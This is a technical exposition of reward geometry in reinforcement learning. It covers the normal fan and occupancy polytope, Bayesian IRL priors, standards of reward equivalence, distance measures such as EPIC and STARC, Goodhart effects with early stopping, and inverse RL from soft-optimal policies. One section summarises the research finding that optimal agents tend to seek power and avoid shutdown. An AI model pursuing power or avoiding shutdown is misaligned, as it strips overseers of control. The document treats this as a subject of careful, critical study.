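*Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* uses the normal fan to study an agent whose reward changes between rounds while the transitions stay fixed. The price of a change is the least return an agent can lose by keeping a policy that was optimal before it. A change within a cone has price 0, however large it is. Changing the reward from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 5, 6) raises one entry by 6, but A remains optimal, so the price is 0. Changing it again to (3, 0, 5, 6) raises one entry by only 1 but moves the reward into B's cone. The return r·μ is now 4 for B and 15/4 for A, so the price is 1/4.

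By the performance difference lemma, we can compute the loss from keeping the old policy by finding the best values under the new reward and adding up what the policy loses at each step. This avoids listing the cones, which are usually far too numerous. Under (3, 0, 5, 6), the best values are 6 and 10. Moving out of state 1 has advantage 0 + 5 − 6 = −1, and A does this with frequency 1/4. If several policies were optimal before the change, we take the smallest of their losses.

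The total loss also depends on when the agent starts to go wrong. In a task of H steps, if a change of reward makes the old policy lose δ at every step from h onward, the total loss is (H − h + 1)δ. The study constructs pairs of tasks in which one entry changes by the same amount but the total loss differs by a factor of H − 1.

In simulations with a single state, the losses of an agent that always kept to the previous optimum had a correlation of 1.00 with the price and 0.89 with the total movement of the reward. The correlation of 1.00 only confirms a theorem about such agents. Across all four algorithms in the experiment, both correlations were about 0.46, so the price poorly predicts other learners' losses.

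When policies tie, the loss from a later change in reward depends on which one the agent chose. Under (5/2, 0, 5, 6), A and B are both optimal. If the reward then changes to (3, 0, 5, 6), an agent that chose B loses nothing, while one that chose A loses 1/4. All of this assumes fixed transitions. If the transitions also change, the polytope and its fan change shape.

### Drawing a reward at random

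If the four rewards in the two-state example are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, all directions in reward space are equally likely. The probability that a policy is optimal is then the share of directions in its cone.

Policy B is optimal when 2a − b − c ≥ 0 and 2c − a − d ≥ 0. These inequalities have coefficient vectors (2, −1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2, −1). Both vectors have length √6 and their dot product is −4, so the cosine of the angle between them is −4/6 and the angle is 131.8°. Shaping moves the reward at right angles to both vectors and doesn't affect either inequality, so the probability that B is optimal depends only on the reward's direction in the plane of the two vectors. In that plane, each inequality holds on a half-plane, and the two half-planes overlap in a wedge of 180° − 131.8° = 48.2°. The probability is therefore 48.2/360, or 13.4%.

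The same calculation gives the other figures in the first column below. The wedge angles in the earlier drawing of the arrows (90° for B) don't give these figures, because p and q are correlated. The other columns show the figures when the four rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, and when the reward depends only on the state and the two states' rewards are independent normal draws.

| Policy | Normal | Uniform | State-only |
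|---|---|---|---|
| A (move in 1, stay in 2) | 28.5% | 28.7% | 50% |
| B (always stay) | 13.4% | 13.9% | 0% |
| C (stay in 1, move in 2) | 28.5% | 28.7% | 50% |
| D (always move) | 29.6% | 28.7% | 0% |

Relatively few rewards make B optimal because staying must be best in both states. If staying gives a much higher reward in one state than in the other, an agent in the worse state should usually leave. With state-only rewards, B and D are optimal only if the two states have equal rewards, which has probability 0.

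### Priors that favour some policies

These probabilities matter in Bayesian IRL, which starts from a prior distribution over rewards and updates it on the observed behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior that gives equal weight to every reward in the cube where all entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this seemingly neutral prior can favour some policies over others before any behaviour is observed.

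Their proof uses an environment with two states and two actions. In state 1, one action stays and the other leads to state 2. In state 2, both actions stay. As γ approaches 1, the policy that takes the first action in both states is optimal when

r(1,stay) ≥ r(2,first) ≥ r(2,second).

Three independent draws from the same distribution fall in a given order with probability 1/6, so this policy is optimal for 1/6 of the cube, a volume of 8/3 out of 16. If all four deterministic policies were equally likely to be optimal, its share would be 1/4. Leaving state 1 is optimal for two thirds of the cube because the agent can then choose the better of two rewards.

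The bias depends on the particular environment. Lazzati and Metelli also show that if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, all deterministic policies have the same expected volume in the cube. This is because swapping the effects of two policies' actions in every state also swaps their cones, and both versions of the environment are equally likely.

To remove the bias in a known environment, they replace the cube with a region defined by values and advantages. The recipe for the normal cone turns values and reductions into rewards by a linear map, which multiplies every volume by the absolute value of its determinant. For a deterministic policy π, this determinant is det(I − γP_π), which is 1/2 for A and C, 1/4 for B and 3/4 for D. The same ranges of values and reductions therefore produce three times as much volume for D as for B.

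Lazzati and Metelli compensate by letting the values range more widely where the determinant is small. For each policy, the values must lie between −C₁K and C₁K, where

K = |det(I − γP_π)|^(−1/|S|),

and no advantage may be below −C₂. The constants C₁ and C₂ are the same for all policies. The volume of the rewards that make π optimal is then

|det(I − γP_π)| × (2C₁K)^|S| × C₂^(|S|(k − 1)).

Raising K to the power |S| cancels the determinant, so every deterministic policy gets the same volume. In the two-state example, values may go up to 2C₁ for B, about 1.41C₁ for A and C, and about 1.15C₁ for D.

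Two policies can have equal volumes of rewards that fit them in one environment and unequal volumes in another. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where both actions in state 1 originally keep the agent there, but in the new environment the second action leads to state 2. Their prior then favours leaving. They use this prior only to average the rewards that fit a demonstrator, and don't claim that real agents' rewards follow it.

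Giving each policy the same weight is also an assumption, since the number of policies depends on how one lists the actions. If the two-state example had two identical ways of staying in state 1, there would be six deterministic policies, four of which stay there. The share of policies that stay in state 1 would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 with no change in what the agent can do.

### Do most rewards favour keeping options open?

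In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and co-authors count rewards to argue that optimal agents tend to keep their options open. They consider rewards that depend only on the state. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to state x, where the agent remains forever. Behind the right door, it can settle in either y or z. To maximise its long-run average reward, the agent should go to whichever of the three states has the highest reward.

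Any three different numbers can be assigned to x, y and z in six orders. x gets the highest number in two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. "Most" in the theorem means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour going right as favour going left.

The proof matches each reward function that favors left with one that favors right. If left is strictly better, then x has the highest reward, so swapping the rewards of x and y makes right strictly better. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many permutations of the rewards favor right as favor left. The same argument works for any discount factor if the possible futures after one action include a copy of the possible futures after the other.

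Such exact copies are rare. For agents that maximise average reward, Turner and co-authors prove a more widely applicable result, which compares only the places where an agent can end up. It covers shutdown if we model shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. If an agent could settle in any of 1,000 states, one of which is shutdown, randomly shuffling distinct rewards among them would give shutdown the highest reward once in 1,000 shuffles on average. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent about to be caught by a ghost could still reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

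Turner and co-authors define power as the best value an agent can achieve from a state, averaged over a distribution of rewards and rescaled to exclude the state's own reward. If each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and settle there has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. Gaining power is not always optimal for most rewards, though, and they describe an environment where it is suboptimal for most. This can happen because power is an average, which a few rewards with very high values can raise, whereas the count gives every permutation equal weight.

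How far this applies to real agents depends partly on where their rewards come from. Counting permutations treats them all as equally likely. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for x and 0 elsewhere, going left is certainly optimal. Turner and co-authors acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count doesn't establish this, though it may be true. It shows only that rewards favouring shutdown are a minority of the permutations, and a designer looking for one might still find it.

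The argument also concerns optimal policies, but trained agents are rarely optimal in complex environments. More fundamentally, a trained agent may not pursue its reward at all. According to a footnote in a later version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, the theory assumes that rewards describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. This is roughly true of a chess program rewarded for winning, but in general the reward only adjusts the agent during training and doesn't guarantee what it will pursue in new situations.

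*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It covers any procedure whose choice depends on a parameter, provided that changing the parameter can redirect the procedure from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. One such procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It chooses B for five of the six numbers, even though it isn't maximising anything. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses A, because changing the parameter can't redirect it. For trained agents, it remains open whether changes to their training redirect them in this way, and which settings developers actually use.

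One can also study the value of keeping options open without counting rewards. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) considers a planner who must decide which first actions to keep available before learning the reward. Dropping the other actions loses no value under any reward if and only if the remaining plans still reach every corner of the set of possible outcomes. Each corner is the unique optimum for some reward, so losing a corner loses value under that reward.

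In one of Yang's examples, a dispatcher chooses among four loading bays, and the outcomes form a rectangle. No single bay gives access to all four corners, but either of two pairs does, so the dispatcher can keep one of those pairs and close the other two bays without loss. This result doesn't require a distribution over rewards, but it also doesn't measure how many rewards would make a missing corner matter.

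### Ranking policies by volume

Volume can also help choose a policy for several people who share an environment but want different things. Maximising the sum of their rewards is sensitive to scale, because doubling one person's reward may change the chosen policy even though that person's preferences are the same. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this by using how highly each person ranks a policy, measured as the share of the occupancy polytope's volume taken up by policies the person likes no better.

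Suppose one person in the two-state example has the reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and prefers A, while another has (1, 0, 0, 0) and prefers C. The kite has an area of 1/8 in the coordinates m₁ and m₂. The only part of it that the first person prefers to B is a triangle with corners at A, B and (1/3, 1/6), whose area is 1/48. B therefore ranks above 5/6 of the kite for this person, and by symmetry for the other person too. No other policy ranks as high for both people, because μ(1,stay) and μ(2,stay) add up to at most 1, and both equal 1/2 under B.

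Adding the two rewards also selects B. Tripling the first person's reward doesn't change the ranks, but the sum becomes (1, 0, 3, 0), which selects A and leaves the second person with nothing.

For any number of people, some policy ranks above at least 1/e (about 37%) of the polytope for every person. Alamdari and colleagues prove this using the polytope's centroid. By Grünbaum's inequality, any flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional polytope leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. This fraction is 4/9 for the kite and approaches 1/e as d grows. The centroid does not depend on what people want, so the method searches for the policy whose lowest rank across people is as high as possible. A related rule, based on the Borda count in voting, maximises the sum of the ranks instead.

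Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can check only one of five warehouses at a time. Five people each cared about a different warehouse, and the sizes of their penalties differed. The researchers estimated the volumes from 500,000 random policies and measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means everyone does equally well. Maximising the lowest rank among the five people gave a Gini index of 0.02, compared with 0.29 for maximising the return of the worst-off person and 0.44 for maximising the total reward. The differing penalty sizes put the last two rules at a disadvantage, but the method is designed to avoid that sensitivity to scale.

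The volume used in a rank measures the policies that do worse under a given reward, unlike the volume of a normal cone, which measures the rewards that make a given policy optimal. B is the least likely of the four deterministic policies to be optimal for a random reward, yet it is the best compromise here.

The ranks also require more information than a person's optimal policy provides. Alamdari and colleagues assume someone has already recovered each reward accurately, up to scale and an added constant. But a normal cone contains many rewards that differ in other ways. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0) both make A the only optimal policy, but B ranks above 5/6 of the kite under the first and only 1/4 under the second.

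## Deciding when two rewards are equivalent

The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0) have the same single optimal policy, A, but rank B and D in opposite orders. B returns 1/2 under either reward, while D returns 0 under (0, 0, 1, 0) and 1 under (0, 2, 1, 0). The difference doesn't matter to someone who will train an agent to optimality in this environment, but it does if the agent may learn a suboptimal policy or if A may become unavailable.

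### Three standards

The table lists standards of equivalence from weakest to strongest. It assumes the agent can start in any state, so that "optimal" has only one meaning.

| The two rewards | In reward space | Test |
|---|---|---|
| share an optimal policy | Some corner's normal cone contains both | The sets of best actions overlap in every state |
| have exactly the same optimal policies | Both lie in the relative interior of the same cone | The sets of best actions are identical in every state |
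| rank all policies alike | r′ = c·r + u, with c > 0 and u in U | Any fixed policy's advantages under r′ are c times those under r |

The best actions under a reward are those with an advantage of 0 under an optimal policy.

Sharing an optimal policy is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. The reward (5/2, 0, 5, 6) shares the optimal policy A with (2, 0, 5, 6) and the optimal policy B with (3, 0, 5, 6), but those last two rewards have no optimal policy in common. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it shares an optimal policy with every other reward.

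Rewards do fall into groups if we put two together when they have exactly the same optimal policies. Each group is the relative interior of one cone of the normal fan, which is the cone without its boundary, and every reward lies in exactly one of these interiors. The two-state example therefore has nine groups. The recipe for the normal cone generates a whole group if the reward of every non-optimal action is lowered by more than 0, since a reduction of 0 would make that action optimal too. In the revised version of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) call such a change of reward an optimality-preserving transformation.

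Rewards in the same group can still lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, imagine a user who ranks three states and a learned reward that gets the best one right but swaps the other two. The agent goes to the best state until that state becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the one the user likes least. In the two-state example, if a sensor failure forces the agent to act the same way in both states, always staying is optimal for (0, 0, 1, 0) and always moving is optimal for (0, 2, 1, 0).

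The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 6) meet the strongest standard. Their difference, (2, 0, 4, 6), is in U, and policy A has the advantages (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2) under both. Under (0, 2, 1, 0), A's advantages are (−3/2, 0, 0, −1/2), which is not a multiple of (−1/2, 0, 0, −3/2). In the kite drawing, rewards that rank all policies in the same order have arrows pointing in the same direction.

### Why only scaling and shaping preserve the ranking

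If r′ = c·r + u, then r′·μ equals c(r·μ) plus a constant, because the shaping term u shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The two rewards therefore rank policies in the same order.

For the converse, suppose r and r′ rank all policies alike. If every policy has the same return under r, the same is true under r′, so both rewards are in U and there is nothing left to prove. Otherwise, let μ₁ be an occupancy measure with the highest return under r, and μ₀ one with the lowest. These also have the highest and lowest returns under r′.

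Take any μ in the polytope. Its return under r lies between those of μ₀ and μ₁, so it equals the return of some mixture ν = tμ₁ + (1 − t)μ₀. This mixture is also in the polytope. Since μ and ν tie under r, they must tie under r′. The return is linear, so

r·μ = t(r·μ₁) + (1 − t)(r·μ₀)

r′·μ = t(r′·μ₁) + (1 − t)(r′·μ₀).

Solving the first equation for t and substituting into the second gives r′·μ = c(r·μ) + k, where

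c = (r′·μ₁ − r′·μ₀) / (r·μ₁ − r·μ₀)

is positive, and c and k are the same for every μ. Every policy then has the same return k under the reward r′ − c·r, so r′ − c·r is in U.

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a more general form of this theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that if the agent can reach every state, the starting distribution doesn't affect whether two rewards rank policies the same way, although it does affect the ranking itself.

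### Rewards that depend on the next state

The general theorem covers rewards r(s,a,s′) that also depend on the next state. Such rewards allow another harmless change, next-state redistribution, which moves reward between possible next states without changing the average Σ P(s′|s,a)r(s,a,s′) for any state and action.

Suppose moving out of state 1 succeeds with probability 3/4. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure averages 3. So does a reward of 3 for either outcome, or a reward of 0 for success and 12 for failure. Only the average affects the expected return, so each policy has the same expected return under all three. The reward for a transition that never happens can be any number.

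Two rewards of this kind rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by some combination of shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. With two states and two actions, r(s,a,s′) has eight entries, and so eight dimensions. Redistribution accounts for four of these and shaping for two, which leaves the two dimensions of the arrow.

Redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If the chance of success drops to 1/2, the three rewards above average 2, 3 and 6. A reward of 106 for success and −306 for failure also averages 3 before the drop, but −100 after it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, redistribution in the old environment can produce any expected reward in the new one.

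Gleave and colleagues want a comparison that also holds in new environments. They count two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by positive scaling and shaping, because such rewards have the same optimal policies whatever the transitions are.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about r(s,a,s′) from various sources. For each source, the table lists the changes to the reward that would leave the data the same.

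| Data | Changes the observer can't detect |
|---|---|
| Best achievable action values Q(s,a) | Redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Any optimality-preserving transformation |
| A soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness | Shaping and redistribution |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
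| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling and rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. The catalogue assumes that a person who compares trajectories with returns G₁ and G₂ prefers the second with probability

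exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β measures how reliable the person is. The frequency of each answer then shows how far apart the returns are. With β = 1, for instance, someone who prefers the second trajectory 73% of the time values it 1 higher. Comparing a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, reveals the transition's exact reward. This depends on knowing the form of the noise. With many other kinds of noise, the frequencies would not reveal the size of the difference.

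Noiseless comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order, which isn't always enough to determine the best action. Suppose a task ends after one action, and the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. But someone who knows only the order of the three outcomes can't rule out that the best one is worth 1.5 instead of 3. The gamble would then average 0.75, and the certain reward would be better.

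Whether the remaining ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward is used for. Let f(r) be the data that a reward r produces, and g(r) what someone wants to compute from r, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂). For example, someone who knows only that A is the sole optimal policy can't tell (0, 0, 1, 0) from (0, 2, 1, 0). This ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy, but not for choosing between B and D. Someone who knows the agent's soft-optimal policy could make either decision correctly. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), an observer of such a policy is guaranteed to recover the true ranking of all policies if the agent behaves according to the assumed model.

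By this criterion, every source in the table except noiseless comparisons of fragments is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. But rewards that differ only by redistribution have the same Q-values, and so the same optimal and soft-optimal policies. Neither Q-values nor anything computed from them can therefore guarantee good behaviour under new transition probabilities, unless the observer assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people or agents produce it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly.

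### Measuring the distance between rewards

A learned reward is rarely exactly equivalent to the true one, so researchers want to measure how far apart the two are. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 100, 0) are far apart but rank all policies alike, while (0, 0, 0.01, 0) and (0, 0, −0.01, 0) are close together but rank them in opposite orders. Better measures remove the harmless differences first, in three steps:

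1. Convert each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by harmless additions such as shaping.
2. Normalise the canonical form by dividing it by its size, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Measure the distance between the two results with a norm, such as the ordinary straight-line length.

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first such measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its canonical form is

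r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)],

where E averages over states S and S′ and an action A, drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Raising the potential of s lowers r(s,a,s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels. The EPIC distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical forms. It ranges from 0 to 1.

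EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so one can compute it without knowing where an agent will operate. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent optimising r₂ instead of r₁ loses a return of at most

16K‖r₁‖/(1 − γ) × EPIC distance,

where K is smaller when the sampled transitions cover those the optimal policies make more fully. They acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss. No distance could do so for all environments, because in an environment where actions have no effect, an agent loses nothing by optimising the wrong reward.

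In the two-state example, with uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 6) is 0.70, even though they rank all policies alike. The distance between (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0) is only 0.56, even though they rank B and D differently. EPIC treats every next state as possible after every action, so it doesn't count the difference between (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 6) as shaping. This is reasonable if the transitions might change, but misleading if they stay the same.

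*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards in a known environment. Its canonical forms remove redistribution as well as shaping. One form lists the advantages of a fixed policy, which can be estimated by sampling. Another subtracts the part of the reward that lies in U, leaving a vector parallel to the occupancy polytope. This second form turns both (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 6) into (−0.2, −0.1, 0.7, −0.4), so the distance between them is 0. It turns (0, 2, 1, 0) into (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0), which is at an angle of 61° to the first vector. After normalisation, half the straight-line distance between the two vectors is 0.51.

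STARC's guarantee concerns the loss from switching policies on the advice of the wrong reward. Suppose an agent switches from π₁ to π₂ because π₂ does at least as well under r₂. Its loss under r₁ is at most

M × STARC distance × (highest return − lowest return under r₁),

where M is the same for all rewards in a given environment. There is also a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller positive constant, that some such switch always reaches. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss. Any two distances with both properties differ by at most a constant factor.

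EPIC has neither property. Suppose two rewards assign the same large number to a transition that never happens and are negatives of each other on all other transitions. They rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance approaches 0 as the large number grows. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds, but it becomes useless because ‖r₁‖ grows too.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a measure that uses the transition probabilities, partly because EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the values can be inaccurate. However, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that impossible transitions can affect DARD too.

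They also compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the return an agent would lose was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same norm. Estimates in larger problems can be much less accurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance was 0. They suggest the estimate was too high because it sums absolute values, which makes all the noise positive. The estimates still put the four rewards they tested in the expected order.

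### When optimising a proxy helps and then hurts

Designers often optimise a proxy because they can't write down the true reward. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, the true return can rise at first and then fall as the agent gets better at the proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues explain this rise and fall using the occupancy polytope in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

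Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the proxy is (0, 4, 1, 0), which adds a bonus of 4 for leaving state 1. The angle between their canonical forms is about 80°. The agent begins by choosing each action half the time. Training then uses steepest ascent, which moves the agent's occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

| Point on the path | Proxy return | True return |
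|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Reaches the side between A and D | 1.90 | 0.29 |
| Ends at D | 2.00 | 0 |

Inside the kite, the path follows the proxy's direction, which is less than 90° from the direction of the true reward, so the true return rises too. On the side between A and D, the agent already leaves state 1 every time, so it can collect the bonus more often only by returning to state 1 more often. It then spends less time staying in state 2, and staying there is the only thing that earns true reward. The agent loses all of its true return while gaining the last 0.10 of proxy return.

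In larger polytopes, the path hits one side after another, and the true return may start to fall at any turn. Karwowski and colleagues show that the proxy return rises more slowly after each turn, because the path points further away from the proxy's direction. The true return is therefore more likely to fall as training continues, and less likely to fall if the proxy is close to the true reward. With the proxy (0, 2, 1, 0), for example, the path reaches the same side but turns towards A, and the true return rises throughout, from 1/4 to 3/8 and then to 3/4.

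Their early-stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved in the polytope) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's canonical form).

If the next step makes an angle of more than 90° − θ with the proxy, it lowers the return under some reward within θ of the proxy. Stopping before that step ensures that the true return never falls during training, as long as the true reward is within θ of the proxy.

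For the proxy (0, 4, 1, 0), the gain per unit of distance drops to 12% of the canonical form's length on the side between A and D. Training continues only while this percentage is above sin θ, which is 99% for θ = 81°, so training stops on reaching that side and keeps a true return of 0.29 instead of 0. For the proxy (0, 2, 1, 0), the gain drops to 22%, which is below the threshold of 87% for θ = 61°. The rule therefore stops the agent at a true return of 3/8, although continuing would have doubled it.

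Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, grids with a cliff, trees and random environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random and mixed them in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% rate is for randomly drawn rewards in these environments, and it could be quite different for proxies that people design.

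Readers raised several objections to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* when the team summarised it in a blog post of the same name. John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true objective everywhere, optimising it comes within 2ε of the best result. In the well-known failures, the proxy stops being close to the objective. For example, when the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the number of dead snakes no longer even roughly matched what the British wanted to achieve.

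One of the paper's authors largely accepted this. The angle between two rewards gives equal weight to all states and actions, but people usually judge a proxy by the situations they have seen, so it can seem accurate even when its angle to the true reward is large. The author concluded that the results are mainly useful for training methods that keep estimating this angle as the policy changes.

Another commenter doubted that reinforcement learning on language models resembles steepest ascent in the polytope. If it doesn't, the geometry may not explain those models' failures. The commenter also called the assumption of randomly chosen rewards extremely dubious, since random vectors in high dimensions are nearly always close to 90° apart.

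Another objection was that the rule would stop training too early to be useful. Suppose an agent playing Mario gets a reward for moving right. Early in training, moving right also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so the proxy initially agrees with a reward for falling into pits. To rule out harm under that reward too, training would have to stop before Mario learned to jump over the first pit. One reply was that a limit on the angle can exclude such perverse rewards, but that finding the limit is a big open question. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements of the true reward, though the rule may give no protection if the estimate is too low.

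## Inferring rewards from policies that randomise

An observer can learn more about a reward from an agent that sometimes takes worse actions than from one that always takes the best, as long as the agent's choices follow a known rule. In the two-state example, the rewards that make policy A optimal fill a four-dimensional cone. If the agent instead maximises its reward r plus a bonus for randomness, the rewards that fit its policy form only a two-dimensional plane, r + U, which contains the true reward and every reward that shaping can turn it into. In the drawing of rewards as arrows, an observer can work out the arrow exactly by watching the randomising agent, but can only narrow it down to A's wedge by watching A.

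This is surprising because an exactly optimal agent that uses every action reveals only that its reward is in U, since it randomises only between equally good actions. An agent with a bonus for randomness also takes worse actions, but the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. The action frequencies therefore measure how much worse each action is.

### Why the agent uses every action

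A soft-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ,aₜ) + βH(π(·|sₜ))],

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in a state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The number β > 0 sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward.

Let V(s) be the best achievable value of a state, including future bonuses, and define Q(s,a) from it as before. In each state the agent chooses probabilities that maximise

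Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) + βH(π(·|s)).

Suppose the agent never takes some action. Shifting a small probability ε to that action adds about βε log(1/ε) to the entropy bonus and lowers the value by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Since log(1/ε) grows without limit as ε shrinks, the gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough. The agent therefore gives every action some probability, however bad the action is.

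At the best choice of probabilities, shifting a little more from one action to another gains nothing. This requires Q(s,a) − β log π(a|s) to be the same for all actions in a state. Averaging over the actions shows that this common number is V(s), so

β log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

An action whose value is lower by β is e times less likely, where e is about 2.7.

### From probabilities to rewards

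Writing out Q(s,a) and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′).

The observer can estimate everything on the right except V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour places no restriction on V. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, and any choice of numbers v(s), exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with the values v. The rewards that fit the policy are therefore β log π plus any element of U.

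Any function v can replace V in the formula, and π will still be optimal for the resulting reward. To see this, suppose each next state s′ has value v(s′) under that reward. Then Q(s,a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s). Because the action probabilities sum to 1, the value of a state is β log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), which here equals v(s) + β log Σ π(a|s) = v(s). So v satisfies the Bellman equation for this reward. For γ < 1 that equation has only one solution, so v is the agent's value function and π is its optimal policy.

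The recipe for the normal cone has the same form, but its reductions are unknown and apply only to unused actions. Here every action has a reduction, −β log π(a|s), which the observer can calculate. Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, while a policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers because its probabilities add up to 1 in each state. That leaves n unknowns, one value per state.

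In the two-state example with reward (0, 0, 1, 0) and β = 1, the soft-optimal agent has values V(1) = 1.76 and V(2) = 2.46 and behaves as follows.

| | (1,stay) | (1,move) | (2,stay) | (2,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Its logarithm | −0.88 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −1.58 |

With these values, the formula returns the original reward. For example, it gives −0.23 + 2.46 − 1/2 · 2.46 = 1 for staying in state 2. An observer who doesn't know the values could choose v = (0, 0), which makes the reward equal to the logarithms. That reward has the arrow (1, −2), the same as (0, 0, 1, 0).

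The logarithms can therefore replace the reward in comparisons between policies. Under them, policy A returns −0.31 and B returns −0.56. The difference is 1/4, as it is under the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses this substitution to estimate differences between policies, with confidence intervals, without choosing one reward. The paper also uses it to predict how the same agent would behave if it lost some options, for example if a platform withdrew a product. The method works only if the transitions and the discount factor stay the same.

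If an agent's reward were the logarithms, all states would be worth 0, so the agent would behave the same way even if it ignored the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. This assumption does no harm in the original environment, but it gives no reason to expect the reward to predict behaviour in another one.

### The same result in econometrics

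Economists had studied this problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In 1987 John Rust used this approach to model the decision of when to replace a bus engine. The agent in such a model never randomises. Before each decision it sees a temporary gain or loss for each action, called a shock, and it takes the action for which Q(s,a) plus the shock is highest. The observer doesn't see the shocks, so the choices look random.

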